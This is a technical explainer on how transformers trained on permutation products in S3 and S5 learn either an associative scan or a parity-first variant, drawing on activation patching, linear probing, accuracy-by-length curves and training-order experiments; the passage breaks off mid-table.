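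The same test works on the right half, which patching the first action does not affect. If the donor's last four actions multiply to 213, inserting its vector at position 7 after round 2 should give 132 followed by 213, which is 231, whatever the donor's first four actions were. This would test a distinctive feature of the AA, that the last position has no information about its state until the final round. As a control, the donor's last four actions could differ from the original run's but have the same product. The answer should then stay the same if the vector holds a product, but might change if the network stores lists.

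Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, ran a test of this kind on six recurrent networks trained on A5. They tested each network at a stage of training when its predictions captured the positions of two of the five objects but not the arrangement of the other three. Grouping the 60 states by those two positions gives 20 classes of three. They replaced the hidden state in a recipient sequence with one from a donor sequence, then continued with the recipient's remaining actions. If the hidden state carries the class, the predictions should match the class reached by applying those actions to the donor's class.

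The experiments also identified which part of the hidden state determined the predictions. Swapping just three directions, or seven in two of the networks, made 90.0% to 99.9% of the predictions over the next 50 positions follow the donor's class, compared with 5% for guessing among 20 classes. Swapping everything else left 89.1% to 99.9% of the predictions following the recipient's class. General damage from the swap could not produce this result, because a match requires a particular class at each later position.

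A transformer is harder to test this way because it spreads the information it will need over many positions, whereas a recurrent network keeps it all in one hidden state. Pythia's layers also may not match the rounds of a scan. An experimenter would first have to work out which stretch of the sequence each vector covers, perhaps with single-position patches. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which swaps states inside transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, warns that replacing a whole vector can transfer several properties at once. The vector at position 3 might contain the action there, the parity so far and products for other trees, as well as the product of interest.

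It also matters whether a swap is scored by any change in the answer or only by a change to the donor's answer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) measures both in models that reason in internal vectors instead of words. Swapping an intermediate state at the first reasoning position changed the answer in 98.7% of cases, and changed it to the donor's answer in 90.1%. Two positions later, the figures were 91.0% and 71.5%. About a fifth of all swaps at that later position therefore changed the answer without producing the donor's, and a measure of change alone would have counted them as successes.

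For a PAA model, the corresponding test is to reverse only the parity. In S3 models, one direction to try is the parity axis of the prism. Moving the last position's vector to the other side along this axis, after the model has computed the parities, should change the answer to the other state in the same cluster. With the clusters $c$, for example, 213 should become 123. The pairings vary between training runs, so the swaps should follow each model's own pairing.

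## What linear probes find at each layer

Patching shows whether the answer depends on a vector, but not what the vector contains. Linear probes can test whether PAA models hold parity in an explicit form. Researchers run the trained network unchanged on many sequences, collect the vectors at one layer, and train a small classifier to recover a quantity such as parity from them.

### The two probes

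Li and colleagues trained two probes for each layer. The state probe predicts the state $s_t$ from the vector $h_{t,l}$, and the parity probe predicts only whether $s_t$ is even or odd. A linear probe for the state has the form

$$p(s\mid h)=\text{softmax}_s(w_s\cdot h+b_s),$$

with one weight vector $w_s$ and one number $b_s$ per state, so 6 of each for S3 and 120 for S5. The network's own weights stay fixed. Li and colleagues trained the probes on vectors from one set of sequences and measured their accuracy on another.

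The probe has to be too weak to multiply permutations itself. If a vector held two permutations side by side, a large classifier could multiply them, so its success would not show that the transformer had. A linear probe cannot multiply them, because each permutation contributes to the scores separately.

Some researchers also check that a probe's success comes from the network's training. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to follow arrows round a ring of 16 nodes and name the node reached after a given number of hops. Probes trained on shuffled labels never exceeded 19% accuracy, where guessing gives about 6%. On an untrained network, probes trained on the correct labels stayed within 0.8 percentage points of guessing. Li and colleagues report neither control, but the failure of their parity probes on AA models is a partial substitute, because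 it shows that such probes do not find parity in every transformer's vectors. Li and colleagues also trained ten probes of each kind on different random parts of the S3 data. The standard deviation in accuracy was below 0.001 at every layer, so the choice of probe data hardly affects the results.

### What each algorithm predicts

A step-by-step algorithm finishes one more state per layer, so for sequences of maximum length $T$, a probe at layer $l$ should read about $l/T$ of the states. A scan doubles the number of finished states at each layer, so the probe should read about $2^l/T$ of them until every state is finished. A constant-depth algorithm finishes all the states at the same layer, regardless of $T$.

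These are shares of finished states, and a probe will also get some unfinished states right by chance. An unfinished position in an exact scan has no information about its state, so in S3 the AA probe should be right at one in six of these positions. If parity is already readable, as in the PAA, the probe should be right at one in three. The table gives the expected probe accuracy for 100 actions, counting the PAA's rounds from the point where the parities are ready.

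| Layers or rounds | Step-by-step: states finished | Scan: states finished | S3 probe accuracy, AA | S3 probe accuracy, PAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 18% | 34% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 18% | 35% |
| 2 | 3% | 4% | 20% | 36% |
| 3 | 4% | 8% | 23% | 39% |
| 4 | 5% | 16% | 30% | 44% |
| 5 | 6% | 32% | 43% | 55% |
| 6 | 7% | 64% | 70% | 76% |
| 7 | 8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In S5, knowing the parity barely improves a guess at the state, so the state probe's accuracy would be almost the same for both mechanisms, and the parity probe is needed to distinguish them. In the PAA, parity probe accuracy should reach 100% at a fixed early layer. In the AA, it should rise along with state probe accuracy if the network stores states in a way that makes parity linearly readable, and stay at 50% otherwise.

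### What the probes found

In all the models, on both S3 and S5, the accuracy of the state probe rises roughly exponentially with depth. A step-by-step algorithm would instead produce a linear rise, and a constant-depth algorithm would produce an early jump. In PAA models, the parity probe succeeds in early intermediate layers, well before the state probe. In AA models, it either fails at every layer or succeeds only at the last.

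The straight line does occur in another kind of transformer. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers, which apply one block of layers repeatedly, to give the running product. When they read out an S5 network's answers on sequences of 32 actions, 13% of the states were correct after 4 loops, 26% after 8, 51% after 16 and 99% after 32, which is almost exactly $l/T$. Training can therefore produce a step-by-step mechanism, and this kind of measurement can detect it.

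"Roughly exponential" describes how the plots look, since Li and colleagues do not fit a curve. Average accuracy could also rise late and steeply under any algorithm if the network converts its results into a readable form only near the end. In one ordinary 32-layer transformer, Sesodia and colleagues found that no node beyond the start was readable in the first 25 layers, and that all three intermediate nodes and the answer became readable between layers 26 and 30.

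Separating the results by sequence length is a better test. In an exact scan, the final state should become readable one round later each time the length doubles. Li and colleagues probed the final state of S3 sequences of 5 to 100 actions and found that, in both types of model, deeper layers linearly encode the states of exponentially longer sequences. If the model converted everything at once in a late layer, shorter sequences would not become readable before longer ones.

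In the same measurements, the state probe on PAA models gives the correct state an average probability of about one third at around layer 2, as expected if it can read only the parity. If it could read the S3 cluster but not the parity, the average would be one half. The average could also be one third if the probe were certain about a fifth of the sequences and guessed on the rest. Parity is the likelier explanation, because a scan would hardly have finished a fifth of the lengths up to 100 by layer 2, and the parity probe succeeds early in the same models.

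The probes also help with the version of the task that describes S3 actions in sentences. Patching showed a faint middle region in the pretrained Pythia, which was hard to interpret because the sentences for swaps and rotations differ in length. Probing avoids this problem because it reads the vector at the final full stop of an unaltered run. In the pretrained model, parity became readable much earlier than the state, as in the PAA. In the model trained from scratch, probe accuracy for parity and state rose at a similar rate. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of an associative algorithm but leave open whether it is strictly the AA.

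### How a state can be readable when its parity is not

A linear probe can identify the state in an AA model but not its parity, even though the state determines the parity. The probe can only find a quantity if the activations are arranged so that a linear function can separate that quantity's values. An arrangement that separates the individual states may not separate the even states from the odd ones.

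If we treat the three digits of each permutation in S3 as coordinates, 123 becomes the point (1, 2, 3). The six points form a regular hexagon, in the order 123, 213, 312, 321, 231, 132. Neighbouring points differ by one swap, so even and odd permutations alternate around the hexagon.

The state probe can identify every state if $w_s$ is the direction from the centre of the hexagon, (2, 2, 2), to the point for $s$, because the correct state then always scores highest. With the point 123 measured from the centre, for example, the scores are 2 for 123, 1 for each of its two neighbours, −1 for each of the next two and −2 for 321 on the opposite side.

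No line separates the even points from the odd points, as a parity probe would require. The even points 123, 312 and 231 average to (2, 2, 2), and so do the odd points 213, 321 and 132. The score $w\cdot h+b$ therefore has the same average over both groups, so it cannot be positive for every even point and negative for every odd one. The best line classifies four of the six points correctly. A probe trained to give accurate probabilities does best by assigning every state a 50% probability of being even.

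In the PAA models' prism, by contrast, the even states lie in one plane and the odd states in a parallel one, so any plane between the two separates the even states from the odd.

*PermuFormer* (2026) describes a similar case in a transformer trained on several permutation tasks. The length of a permutation is the number of pairs of objects whose order it reverses, and the permutation is odd exactly when its length is odd. A linear probe could read the length from the initial representation of the prompt, but it could not read the parity until the model had generated intermediate tokens. Parity alternates as the length increases by one, as it does around the hexagon. *PermuFormer* therefore warns that a linear probe's failure does not show that the information is missing. An AA model could likewise have a linearly readable count of odd actions in its early layers while the parity probe stays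 at 50%.

The hexagon is only an illustration, and nobody has reported finding one in an AA model. If each state's vectors stay close to a central point and the six centres span five dimensions, as six equally distant points do, a linear probe can separate any group of states from the rest. So when a parity probe fails where the state probe succeeds, either the centres span fewer dimensions or each state's vectors vary so widely that the groups overlap.

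Li and colleagues projected the final-layer vectors of an S3 AA model onto the three directions of greatest variation, which account for 41.8% of the variance. Even and odd states are mixed together in this plot, but the plot omits the other 58.2% of the variance, so it cannot show on its own that parity is unreadable. The probe is stronger evidence because it can use every direction. For a second AA model, a GPT-2 trained from scratch, they used three directions that account for 49.9% of the variance, and a plane cleanly separates even from odd states. This separation also holds in the full space, because a plane that separates the projected points corresponds to a linear rule for the original vectors.

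### Readable information and used information

The probes find parity in S3 PAA models at around layer 2, while patching suggested layers 3 to 5. Some of the gap may come from comparing different models, since the patching range covers both S3 and S5, and the strongest parity heads are in layers 0 and 1 of the S3 model but in layers 2 and 3 of the S5 model. The layer 2 estimate is also approximate. At layer 3, the ten S3 parity probes varied about a hundred times as much as at layer 2, though still very little, which may mean that parity was only partly readable there.

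If the gap is real, the parity that the probe reads at layer 2 does not yet determine the answer. In the corrupted run, the last position already holds the wrong parity at that layer. If the network simply carried this parity forward, restoring the earlier positions after that layer would not correct the answer's parity. Yet restoring them before about layers 3 to 5 does correct it, so the last position must still be receiving parity information from other positions. Later heads might recount the odd actions, or add the counts from parts of the sequence that earlier heads missed.

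Researchers have found much larger gaps in other networks. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) studied how Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer language model, represents the expertise of a conversation partner. A probe for four levels of expertise was most accurate at layer 8, at 79%. They then added the difference between two levels of expertise to the model's vectors at different layers and measured the fraction that reached the last layer. It was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40. Later layers may have retrieved the expertise again from the conversation, much as later heads may recount the odd actions. The study covers one model and 28 synthetic conversations, so we can't infer layer numbers for Pythia from it.

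Information can also stay readable in the residual stream after the network has stopped using it. Sesodia and colleagues applied their looped model's output head after each loop. The head gave at most 10% probability to nodes the walk had already passed, although a probe could still read each of those nodes for about two more loops. A similar gap can appear during training. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) found that, in Pythia models of several sizes, a probe could read its target variable almost perfectly from step 1,000 onward, while the variable had almost no detectable effect on the output.

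A linear probe can also first succeed at a layer after the one where the network computed the quantity, because the network may have held it earlier in another form. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that the loop at which they can decode a stable answer is only an upper bound on when the computation finished. In one of Sesodia and colleagues' looped models, hops 2 to 7 of an eight-hop walk never became linearly readable, but the model still gave the right answer.

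Probing and patching can therefore disagree. If a network computed parity early but stored it in a form like the hexagon, patching would suggest the PAA and probing would suggest the AA. If it held a readable parity that it never used, the results would be reversed. Li and colleagues found that a model had AA-type probing results if and only if it had AA-type patching results. They do not say how many models they compared, but the agreement is good evidence that PAA models use the parity that the probes find.

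## Accuracy by sequence length and the order of learning

The two mechanisms should also make different mistakes, which can be seen in the network's answers without probing or patching. Li and colleagues tested trained models on new sequences of various lengths and measured state accuracy, the share of answers that are exactly right, and parity accuracy, the share with the right parity. For example, if the true state is 213 and the network answers 132, the state is wrong but the parity is right, because both permutations are single swaps.

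### Where accuracy falls

The models generally answer almost perfectly up to a certain sequence length, beyond which accuracy falls steeply. Li and colleagues define the cutoff length as the point where accuracy drops below 98%. They plot curves for four Pythia-160M models, one AA model and one PAA model for each group. The state and parity cutoffs are equal in the AA models, but in the PAA models parity accuracy stays high on much longer sequences than state accuracy does.

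The March 2025 preprint by Li and colleagues places the cutoffs close to 100 actions, the length of the training sequences. According to the version published in July, models generalize perfectly up to that length. A PAA model's parity cutoff is much longer than its state cutoff, so if it tracked states perfectly up to 100 actions, it would have to track parity accurately well beyond that.

Here, "generalize" means to track states correctly in new sequences of lengths covered in training. The training loss covers the state at every position, so a 60-action test has a familiar length. *On the “Induction Bias” in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) points out that research on transformers' weakness at state tracking has mostly tested inputs longer than those in training. A model that predicts states incorrectly before 100 actions has a more basic problem, because it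 has not fully learned its training task.

### Why the fall is steep

Occasional multiplication errors would not produce a steep fall. The product of $n$ actions takes $n-1$ multiplications, and a single wrong one always spoils the result. If each goes wrong independently with probability $\delta$, the chance that none does is

$$(1-\delta)^{n-1}.$$

For accuracy to be 98% at 100 actions, $\delta$ has to be about 1 in 4,900. The same network would be 96% accurate at 200 actions and would not fall to 50% until about 3,400.

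A scan that runs out of rounds fails much more abruptly. After six rounds of the associative algorithm, each position holds the product of at most 64 actions. The final answer is right for 64 actions, but with 65 the last position holds $a_1\cdots a_{64}$, without $a_0$. That product equals the state only when $a_0$ is the identity, so in S3 one extra action lowers accuracy from 100% to one in six. A trained network need not follow the textbook scan exactly, but if it multiplies stretches of actions in a tree, it should have a similar limit.

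A cutoff near 100 could also have a simpler cause, the length of the training sequences. These contain at most 100 actions, and no head has to retrieve information from more than 99 positions back, so the network may fail on longer sequences even if it has enough layers for them. A state cutoff well below 100 is therefore better evidence of a limit in the scan itself.

### Why the two cutoffs coincide or separate

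An answer with the right state always has the right parity, so the parity cutoff cannot be shorter than the state cutoff. An AA model has no separate source of parity, so when its scan fails, state and parity accuracy should fall together.

They do not fall to the same level, however. Suppose that an AA model knows the state for a fraction $k$ of sequences and guesses at random on the rest. For S5, its accuracies are

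$$\text{state}=k+\frac{1-k}{120},\qquad \text{parity}=k+\frac{1-k}{2}.$$

Half of the guesses have the right parity, so when state accuracy falls to 98%, parity accuracy is still 99%. Parity accuracy falls to 98% only when state accuracy is about 96%. The two cutoffs coincide only because the fall is steep. In the network with occasional errors, state accuracy took another hundred actions to fall from 98% to 96%, so its parity cutoff would be about twice its state cutoff even though it has no separate parity mechanism. A gap between the cutoffs therefore isn't enough to identify a PAA model. Parity accuracy that stays near 100% after state accuracy has collapsed is stronger evidence.

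The PAA predicts this. It takes only a few layers to compute parity by counting the odd actions, while its scan takes more rounds for longer sequences. If the scan also has to wait for the parities, a three-layer delay would reduce the longest sequence it can handle by about a third, at Merrill and Sabharwal's rate of almost five layers per doubling of sequence length.

### Correct parity and no other knowledge

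A PAA model should still do better than random guessing on sequences too long for its scan. Parity rules out half of the states, and the rest are equally likely when the actions are random, so the model's accuracy should level off at one in three on S3 and one in 60 on S5. An AA model that can no longer track the state should fall to half those accuracies.

In S3, the state curve alone could therefore separate the mechanisms, because floors of 33% and 17% are easy to tell apart. In S5, the floors are 1.7% and 0.8%, which look the same on a plot from 0 to 100%, so the parity curve is needed to distinguish the mechanisms.

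The S5 floor could also be higher if a PAA model keeps some information besides parity. A network that also kept the position of object 1, which Li and colleagues found in their S5 plot, would be right about one time in 12, or 8%. State accuracy beyond the cutoff would then measure how much of the complement the model retains when it can't compute the full product.

### The order of learning

The mechanisms also differ during training. Li and colleagues followed two Pythia models on S5, one of each type. The AA model improved at parity and state together. The PAA model first learned the parity of the states at all 100 positions, and then the states themselves. These patterns separate early enough that Li and colleagues use them to label other runs after 10,000 updates, about 7% of full training.

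In AA models, state accuracy and parity accuracy rise together, but they are not equal. By the formulas above, an AA model that knows 40% of the states and guesses the rest has a state accuracy of about 40% and a parity accuracy of 70%. As it learns more states, its parity accuracy rises linearly with its state accuracy. A PAA model does not follow this relationship in its first phase, when its parity accuracy approaches 100% while it still gets many states wrong.

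Both models succeeded on short sequences first and then on longer ones. This order is natural for a scan, and parity also has to be learned gradually, starting with short sequences. If a network leaves even one random action out of its count, it gets the parity right only half the time, the same as by guessing, so counting nearly all of 100 actions doesn't lower the loss. A complete count of two or three actions is much easier to find, and it already lowers the loss at the early positions.

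### What parity is worth in the loss

A network that spreads its probability evenly over all six states of S3 has a training loss of $\ln 6$ at each position. If it spreads its probability evenly over only the three states with the correct parity, its loss is $\ln 3$, which is lower by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The reduction is the same in S5, but it is a smaller fraction of the starting loss, which is $\ln 120$.

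| | S3 | S5 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per position with no knowledge | $\ln 6\approx1.79$ | $\ln 120\approx4.79$ |
| Loss per position with parity only | $\ln 3\approx1.10$ | $\ln 60\approx4.09$ |
| Share of the loss that parity removes | 39% | 14% |
| Fully known states, out of 100, that would save as much | about 39 | about 14 |

The upper row is the starting point only for a network that already answers with permutations. A pretrained language model can also assign probability to thousands of other tokens, so its loss may start higher and fall quickly as it learns to answer with permutations.

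If a PAA model learned parity and nothing else in its first phase, its S5 loss would level off at 4.09 per position. But Li and colleagues found that both models solve short sequences early, so the plateau should be lower. If the network knows the first $k$ states and only the parity of the other $100-k$, the average loss is

$$\left(1-\frac{k}{100}\right)\ln 60.$$

The loss is 3.07 with 25 known states and 2.05 with 50. Parity lowers the loss by at most 0.69, so it cannot alone explain a plateau well below 4.09. The loss alone also cannot identify the mechanism, because an AA model that does not learn parity separately reaches 3.07 with 36 known states. The separate accuracies for parity and state show the two phases.

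The calculation suggests why a network might learn parity first. Knowing the parity at all 100 positions reduces the total loss by about 69, while knowing one more state reduces it by at most 4.79 in S5 and 1.79 in S3. Once the network knows parity, the benefit of each new state shrinks by $\ln 2$, which is 39% in S3 but only 14% in S5. This could slow the second phase in S3, but it is unlikely to explain a large delay in S5. The calculation also doesn't explain why some networks become AA models, since learning parity would reduce their loss by the same amount.

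### Do AA models perform better?

In the abstract of the March preprint, Li and colleagues say only that the two mechanisms have "markedly different robustness properties". They write in the published abstract that models that learn the associative algorithm "tend to generalize better and converge faster". In a summary for general readers, they call the associative strategy more reliable, especially for longer problems. The body of the March version already reports both advantages, with curves for the same number of models, so the change in the abstract did not come from a larger comparison. They are more cautious in the introductions to both versions, where they say that the mechanism "sometimes" has a significant effect on long sequences.

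The evidence for better generalization consists mainly of the four Pythia curves, with one model of each type per group. Li and colleagues describe the advantage as a general tendency and do not state its size for S3 and S5 separately. Even if the AA model generalized to longer sequences in both groups, this would happen by chance one time in four if the mechanism made no difference. The evidence for faster convergence is weaker, because the training curves compare only one AA model with one PAA model, both on S5. Li and colleagues trained models with up to 12 different orderings of the data for another experiment, but they do not report average cutoffs and learning times over those runs, which would have provided a much better comparison.

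Results from five GPT-2 models trained on gradually longer sequences support the same conclusion. The two AA models extended their success from 25 to 50 actions, and the three PAA models did not. But this evidence is partly circular if the labels come from accuracy curves. A model would then be labeled PAA because its state predictions fail at shorter lengths than its parity predictions. A PAA model whose scan worked at the same lengths as its parity predictions would look like an AA model.

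The two advantages are also hard to separate. Li and colleagues report that AA models tend to reach a lower final loss, but that loss is averaged over the same 100 positions as the accuracy curves. If a PAA model predicts the first 80 states in S5 with near certainty but only the parity of the other 20, its average loss is 0.82, while a model that predicts all 100 states with near certainty has a loss near zero. For lengths up to 100, a longer state cutoff and a lower loss are therefore largely the same result. The PAA model might also catch up with more training, which would mean its shorter cutoff reflects slower learning rather than a lasting limit. Training both models until their state cutoffs stop changing would show which explanation is right.

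One experiment suggests that how well a PAA model handles long sequences depends partly on how the network learns the algorithm. Li and colleagues added a loss term that rewarded an early layer for making parity linearly readable. A second version rewarded the layer for making both parity and the original action readable. Both versions consistently produced PAA models, but those from the second typically generalized better. Some PAA models may therefore fail on long sequences because their early layers lose information about individual actions that the later scan needs.

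## What decides which mechanism a model learns

The order of the training data can be enough to change which mechanism a model learns. No property of the network alone therefore determines the mechanism, but some properties affect how likely each one is. Li and colleagues estimated these probabilities by training many models, then shifted them by training models on other tasks first.

### How often each mechanism appears

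The models differed in architecture (GPT-2 or Pythia), size, starting weights and the order of their training data, with up to 12 different orders. GPT-2 models split about evenly between AA and PAA, whether they started from pretrained or random weights. Pythia models tended to learn AA when pretrained and PAA when started from random weights. Some runs fitted neither type. The table also shows results for models trained on something else before the S3 task.

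| Training before the S3 task | GPT-2 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | about half AA, half PAA | mostly PAA |
| Ordinary text | about half AA, half PAA | mostly AA |
| Topic-model documents, from random weights | always AA | always AA |
| Uniformly random permutations | no change in the odds | no change in the odds |
| Parity, from random weights | PAA | PAA |
| Ordinary text, then parity | not reported | PAA |

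"About half" is a rough estimate for any one kind of model. If 6 of 12 runs become AA models, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 79%. Pooling runs across model sizes gives a better estimate if size has no effect. Li and colleagues conclude that its effect is minimal, because the proportions varied little between sizes.

That result counts against the explanation that networks fall back on parity because they lack the depth for a full scan. Larger versions of a model usually have more layers, so if this explanation were right, they should become AA models more often.

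The counts use the early labels, which are based on accuracy curves after 10,000 updates rather than on full patching and probing. The training curves supporting this shortcut come from two models on S5, but the breakdown by size is for S3. An AA model that learned parity slightly before the state could get the wrong label. Patching a sample of the same models at the end of training would show how often this happens.

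### What differs between GPT-2 and Pythia

Li and colleagues name three architectural differences that might matter, but they did not test them separately.

The first is how the networks represent position. Among networks with random starting weights, PAA models are less common in GPT-2 than in Pythia, even though GPT-2's position codes give its first layer a way to count odd actions that Pythia's rotary embeddings do not.

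Pythia's parallel layout also doubles the layers needed for each round of a textbook scan, which could favor parity as a first step. This explanation fits the Pythia models trained from scratch, but the pretrained ones have the same layout and mostly become AA models.

GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read tokens and to score them as answers, while Pythia learns a separate set for each. If actions and states share tokens, GPT-2 can't arrange its answer vectors by parity without arranging its input vectors the same way. It is hard to say which mechanism this would favour.

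Architecture alone also cannot explain why pretraining changes the odds of learning each mechanism in Pythia but not in GPT-2. The difference in pretraining text may play a part. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which did not exist when GPT-2 was released.

Testing the three differences would take fairly little computation. They can be combined in eight ways, and training each combination on 12 data orders for 10,000 updates would take about as much computation as seven full training runs.

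The effect of pretraining may also depend on how the task is written. When S3 actions were described in sentences, the pretrained Pythia looked more like a PAA model and the one trained from scratch more like an AA model, the reverse of the usual pattern. The comparison used only one model of each kind, so the reversal could easily be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that pretrained Pythia models favour the AA in ordinary text.

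### Training on parity first

The most direct way to produce a PAA model is to teach it parity first. Li and colleagues trained randomly initialized GPT-2 and Pythia models to output 1 if the state was odd and 0 if it was even, then switched them to the S3 task, where they learned the PAA. Pretrained Pythia models also consistently learned the PAA when trained this way, so pretraining on ordinary text does not force them to learn the AA.

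A likely reason is that the network already computes parity when the new task begins. It can reduce its loss from $\ln 6$ to $\ln 3$ per position just by learning which three permutations are even and which three are odd. After that, the loss does not favor replacing the parity computation with a scan that tracks everything together.

Adding the loss term for parity during training on the S3 task itself had the same effect. Li and colleagues computed this loss with a linear classifier attached to an early layer, such as layer 3, where probes usually detect parity in PAA models. They trained the classifier together with the network.

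Both results follow partly from how one identifies a PAA model. A network that starts the S3 task with accurate parity will almost certainly be ahead on parity after 10,000 updates, even if it later develops an AA. The extra loss trains the chosen layer to encode parity, so a parity probe will succeed there whether or not later layers use parity. Patching would be a better test because it shows whether the answer depends on a separately computed parity, but Li and colleagues report no patching results for these models.

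### Starting with short sequences

Li and colleagues also tried to favour the AA by starting training on short sequences, where they expected parity to be less useful. They trained GPT-2 models on the first 10 actions, then the first 25, 50 and 100, for a fixed number of epochs at each stage.

The loss gives some support to this reasoning. In S3, knowing the parity of every state lowers the loss as much as knowing about 39% of the states completely. That is about four states in a sequence of ten actions, which a scan can compute in two rounds, and 39 states in a sequence of 100, which take six rounds. On long sequences, a model therefore has to learn much more of the scan before the scan lowers the loss as much as parity does.

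The schedule had no obvious effect. Two of the five models became AA models and three became PAA models, a split similar to GPT-2's without the schedule. But five runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect. If the schedule had raised the AA rate from one half to two thirds, five runs would still produce two or fewer AA models about one time in five.

After training on 25 actions, all five models predicted both state and parity perfectly. The two types became distinguishable only at 50 actions, where the PAA models failed. Li and colleagues take this as further evidence that the mechanism forms early. But perfect accuracy on both state and parity doesn't show which mechanism a model has, so the models might already have differed at 25 actions, or the longer sequences might have caused the difference. Patching the models at the end of the 25-action stage would distinguish these possibilities.

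### Why short products help a network learn a scan

The schedule may also have made little difference because ordinary training already includes short sequences. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* that such examples can make an otherwise intractable composition task tractable.

In their task, a network has to discover $k$ hidden permutations of $N$ objects, $\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_k$, which stay the same throughout training. Each input contains $k$ visible permutations, $\sigma_1,\ldots,\sigma_k$, and an object $x$. The network must find where $x$ ends up after the hidden and visible permutations act in turn:

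$$f_\pi(\sigma,x)=(\sigma_k\circ\pi_k\circ\cdots\circ\sigma_1\circ\pi_1)(x).$$

Here the rightmost permutation acts first. A transformer with $\log_2 k+1$ layers can compute this exactly. Its first layer applies the hidden permutations, and each later layer doubles the length of the stretch it has composed.

Finding the right weights is much harder. Wang and colleagues consider learners that access the data only through approximate averages, a standard model that covers many forms of gradient descent. They prove that if the training data contain only the answers to full $k$-step problems, such a learner needs either a number of averages that grows exponentially with $k$ or averages that are exponentially precise. In principle, about $kN\log N$ examples contain enough information to identify the hidden permutations. But a partly correct solution has almost no correlation with the right answer,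 so the learner gets no sign that it is making progress.

Training on compositions of length 1, 2, 4 and so on removes this obstacle. With this curriculum, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially in $k$ and $N$. One layer learns its part at each stage.

The same guarantee holds if the training data mix all these lengths from the start. The layers still learn in order. At first, every layer spreads its attention evenly and fetches an average that contains no useful signal, so the next layer has nothing to learn from. Once the first layer attends to the right positions, the second layer receives a useful gradient, and then the third does.

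Wang and colleagues also tested this on a standard transformer with feedforward blocks and learned embeddings. Training it only on four-step compositions failed, but training it on a mixture of one-, two- and four-step compositions worked.

The loss that Li and colleagues used resembles such a mixture, because it includes the states after 1, 2, 4 and more actions, up to 100. This could explain why their networks learned short sequences first without a curriculum. However, the S3 and S5 targets always start with the first action, while the mixture in the theorem includes stretches that start anywhere. To compute $s_7$, a scan also needs the product of actions 4 to 7, for which the loss provides no direct target. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so learning to multiply the first few actions may also teach it to multiply later stretches.

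The theorem also concerns a simpler network, with one attention head per layer, no feedforward blocks and some weights fixed in advance to suit the solution. The theorem's lower bound relies on the hidden permutations, so it does not prove that ordinary products in S3 or S5 are hard to learn from final answers alone. More direct evidence for that comes from He and colleagues' networks, which failed when trained only on final answers.

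Easy examples help to explain how a network can learn either the AA or the PAA, but not which one it learns. Both mechanisms need a scan, and short examples can help with parity too. Wang and colleagues note that a similar difficulty arises in finding the parity of an unknown subset of bits, and that training on intermediate parities overcomes it.

### A bias towards simple representations

A result by Marchetti and colleagues predicts that parity should come first, at least in two-layer networks. They study networks whose weights start close to zero. At first the neurons have almost no effect on the output, and each one gradually aligns with one of the group's basic matrix representations. The neurons aligned with the highest-scoring representation then grow quickly and learn its part of the task. The process repeats among the remaining neurons for the rest of the task.

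For the representations of S3 and S5, the score is proportional to

$$\frac{\|\hat x[\rho]\|^{k+1}}{n_\rho^{(k-1)/2}},$$

where $k$ is the number of actions, $n_\rho$ is the size of the matrices, and $\|\hat x[\rho]\|$ measures how strongly the input vectors express the representation $\rho$. If every permutation has its own input coordinate, all the strengths are equal and parity comes first because its matrices have size 1.

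The bias should be greater in S5, where the smallest matrices after parity have size 4, than in S3, where they have size 2. Parity's advantage in the score is a factor of $2^{k-1}$ in S5 for $k$ actions. With eight actions, that factor is 128, compared with about 11 in S3.

Marchetti and colleagues checked the order of learning by training networks on sequences of two to five symmetries of a triangle, which form the same group as S3. The networks learned parity before the 2-by-2 matrices, and the delay between the two grew with the length of the sequence. The scale of the initial weights also changed with length, so the growth in the delay can't be attributed to length alone.

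The two phases of PAA training may not be the same phenomenon, because the bias is strong only when a network multiplies many actions at once. A scan multiplies two products at a time, so $k$ is 2 in each round and parity's advantage is only a factor of 1.4 in S3 and 2 in S5. The training loss also contains many short products, for which the bias is weak.

Learning parity first would not necessarily produce a PAA model either. In S3, the 2-by-2 matrices identify the whole permutation, including its parity, which is the sign of the matrix's determinant. A network that learned these matrices could multiply them in a scan without using parity separately. The clusters in PAA models, by contrast, do not encode parity. The theorem concerns the order in which a network learns representations and does not cover a later computation that needs both parity and a complement.

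The proof also assumes squared-error loss and a polynomial activation function. Marchetti and colleagues tried other activation functions on cyclic groups. With GELU, which GPT-2 and Pythia use, the learning order was similar for two elements, but with three the networks seemed to learn several representations at about the same time.

Comparing S3 with S5 would test whether this bias determines which mechanism a transformer learns. If it does, PAA models should be more common in S5, where the bias is much stronger. The comparison would require the same architectures, starting weights and data orders for both groups.

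The strength of each representation in the input could matter more than the number of actions. Parity loses its lead in S3 if the input vectors express the 2-by-2 representation more strongly than parity by a factor of more than

$$2^{(k-1)/(2(k+1))}.$$

This factor is 1.12 for two actions and 1.31 for eight, and it never exceeds 1.42, however long the sequence. A moderate change in the input vectors can therefore reverse the order at any length. A transformer learns its input vectors, and pretraining changes them. The theorem assumes fixed vectors of a special form, so we cannot use it to predict what happens in Pythia, but it suggests one way pretraining could affect which mechanism a model learns.

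### Why does topic-model pretraining produce AA models?

The most puzzling result comes from documents that contain no products. Li and colleagues wanted a controlled way to study how next-token prediction, the usual pretraining task for language models, affects the mechanism. They generated 100-token documents from a topic model whose only words were the six elements of S3.

A topic model has a fixed set of topics, here four, each with its own word frequencies. To generate a document, it samples the proportion of each topic. For each token, it then samples a topic according to those proportions and a word from that topic. With $\alpha=0.3$ for topics and $\beta=0.1$ for words, one or two topics usually dominate a document and a few words dominate each topic.

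Randomly initialized GPT-2 and Pythia models always became AA models on S3 if they first learned to predict the next token in such documents. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second set of word frequencies and again got AA models in both families. The table shows the two most common permutations in each topic and the total share of odd permutations.

| Topic | First set | Odd | Second set | Odd |
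|---|---|---|---|---|
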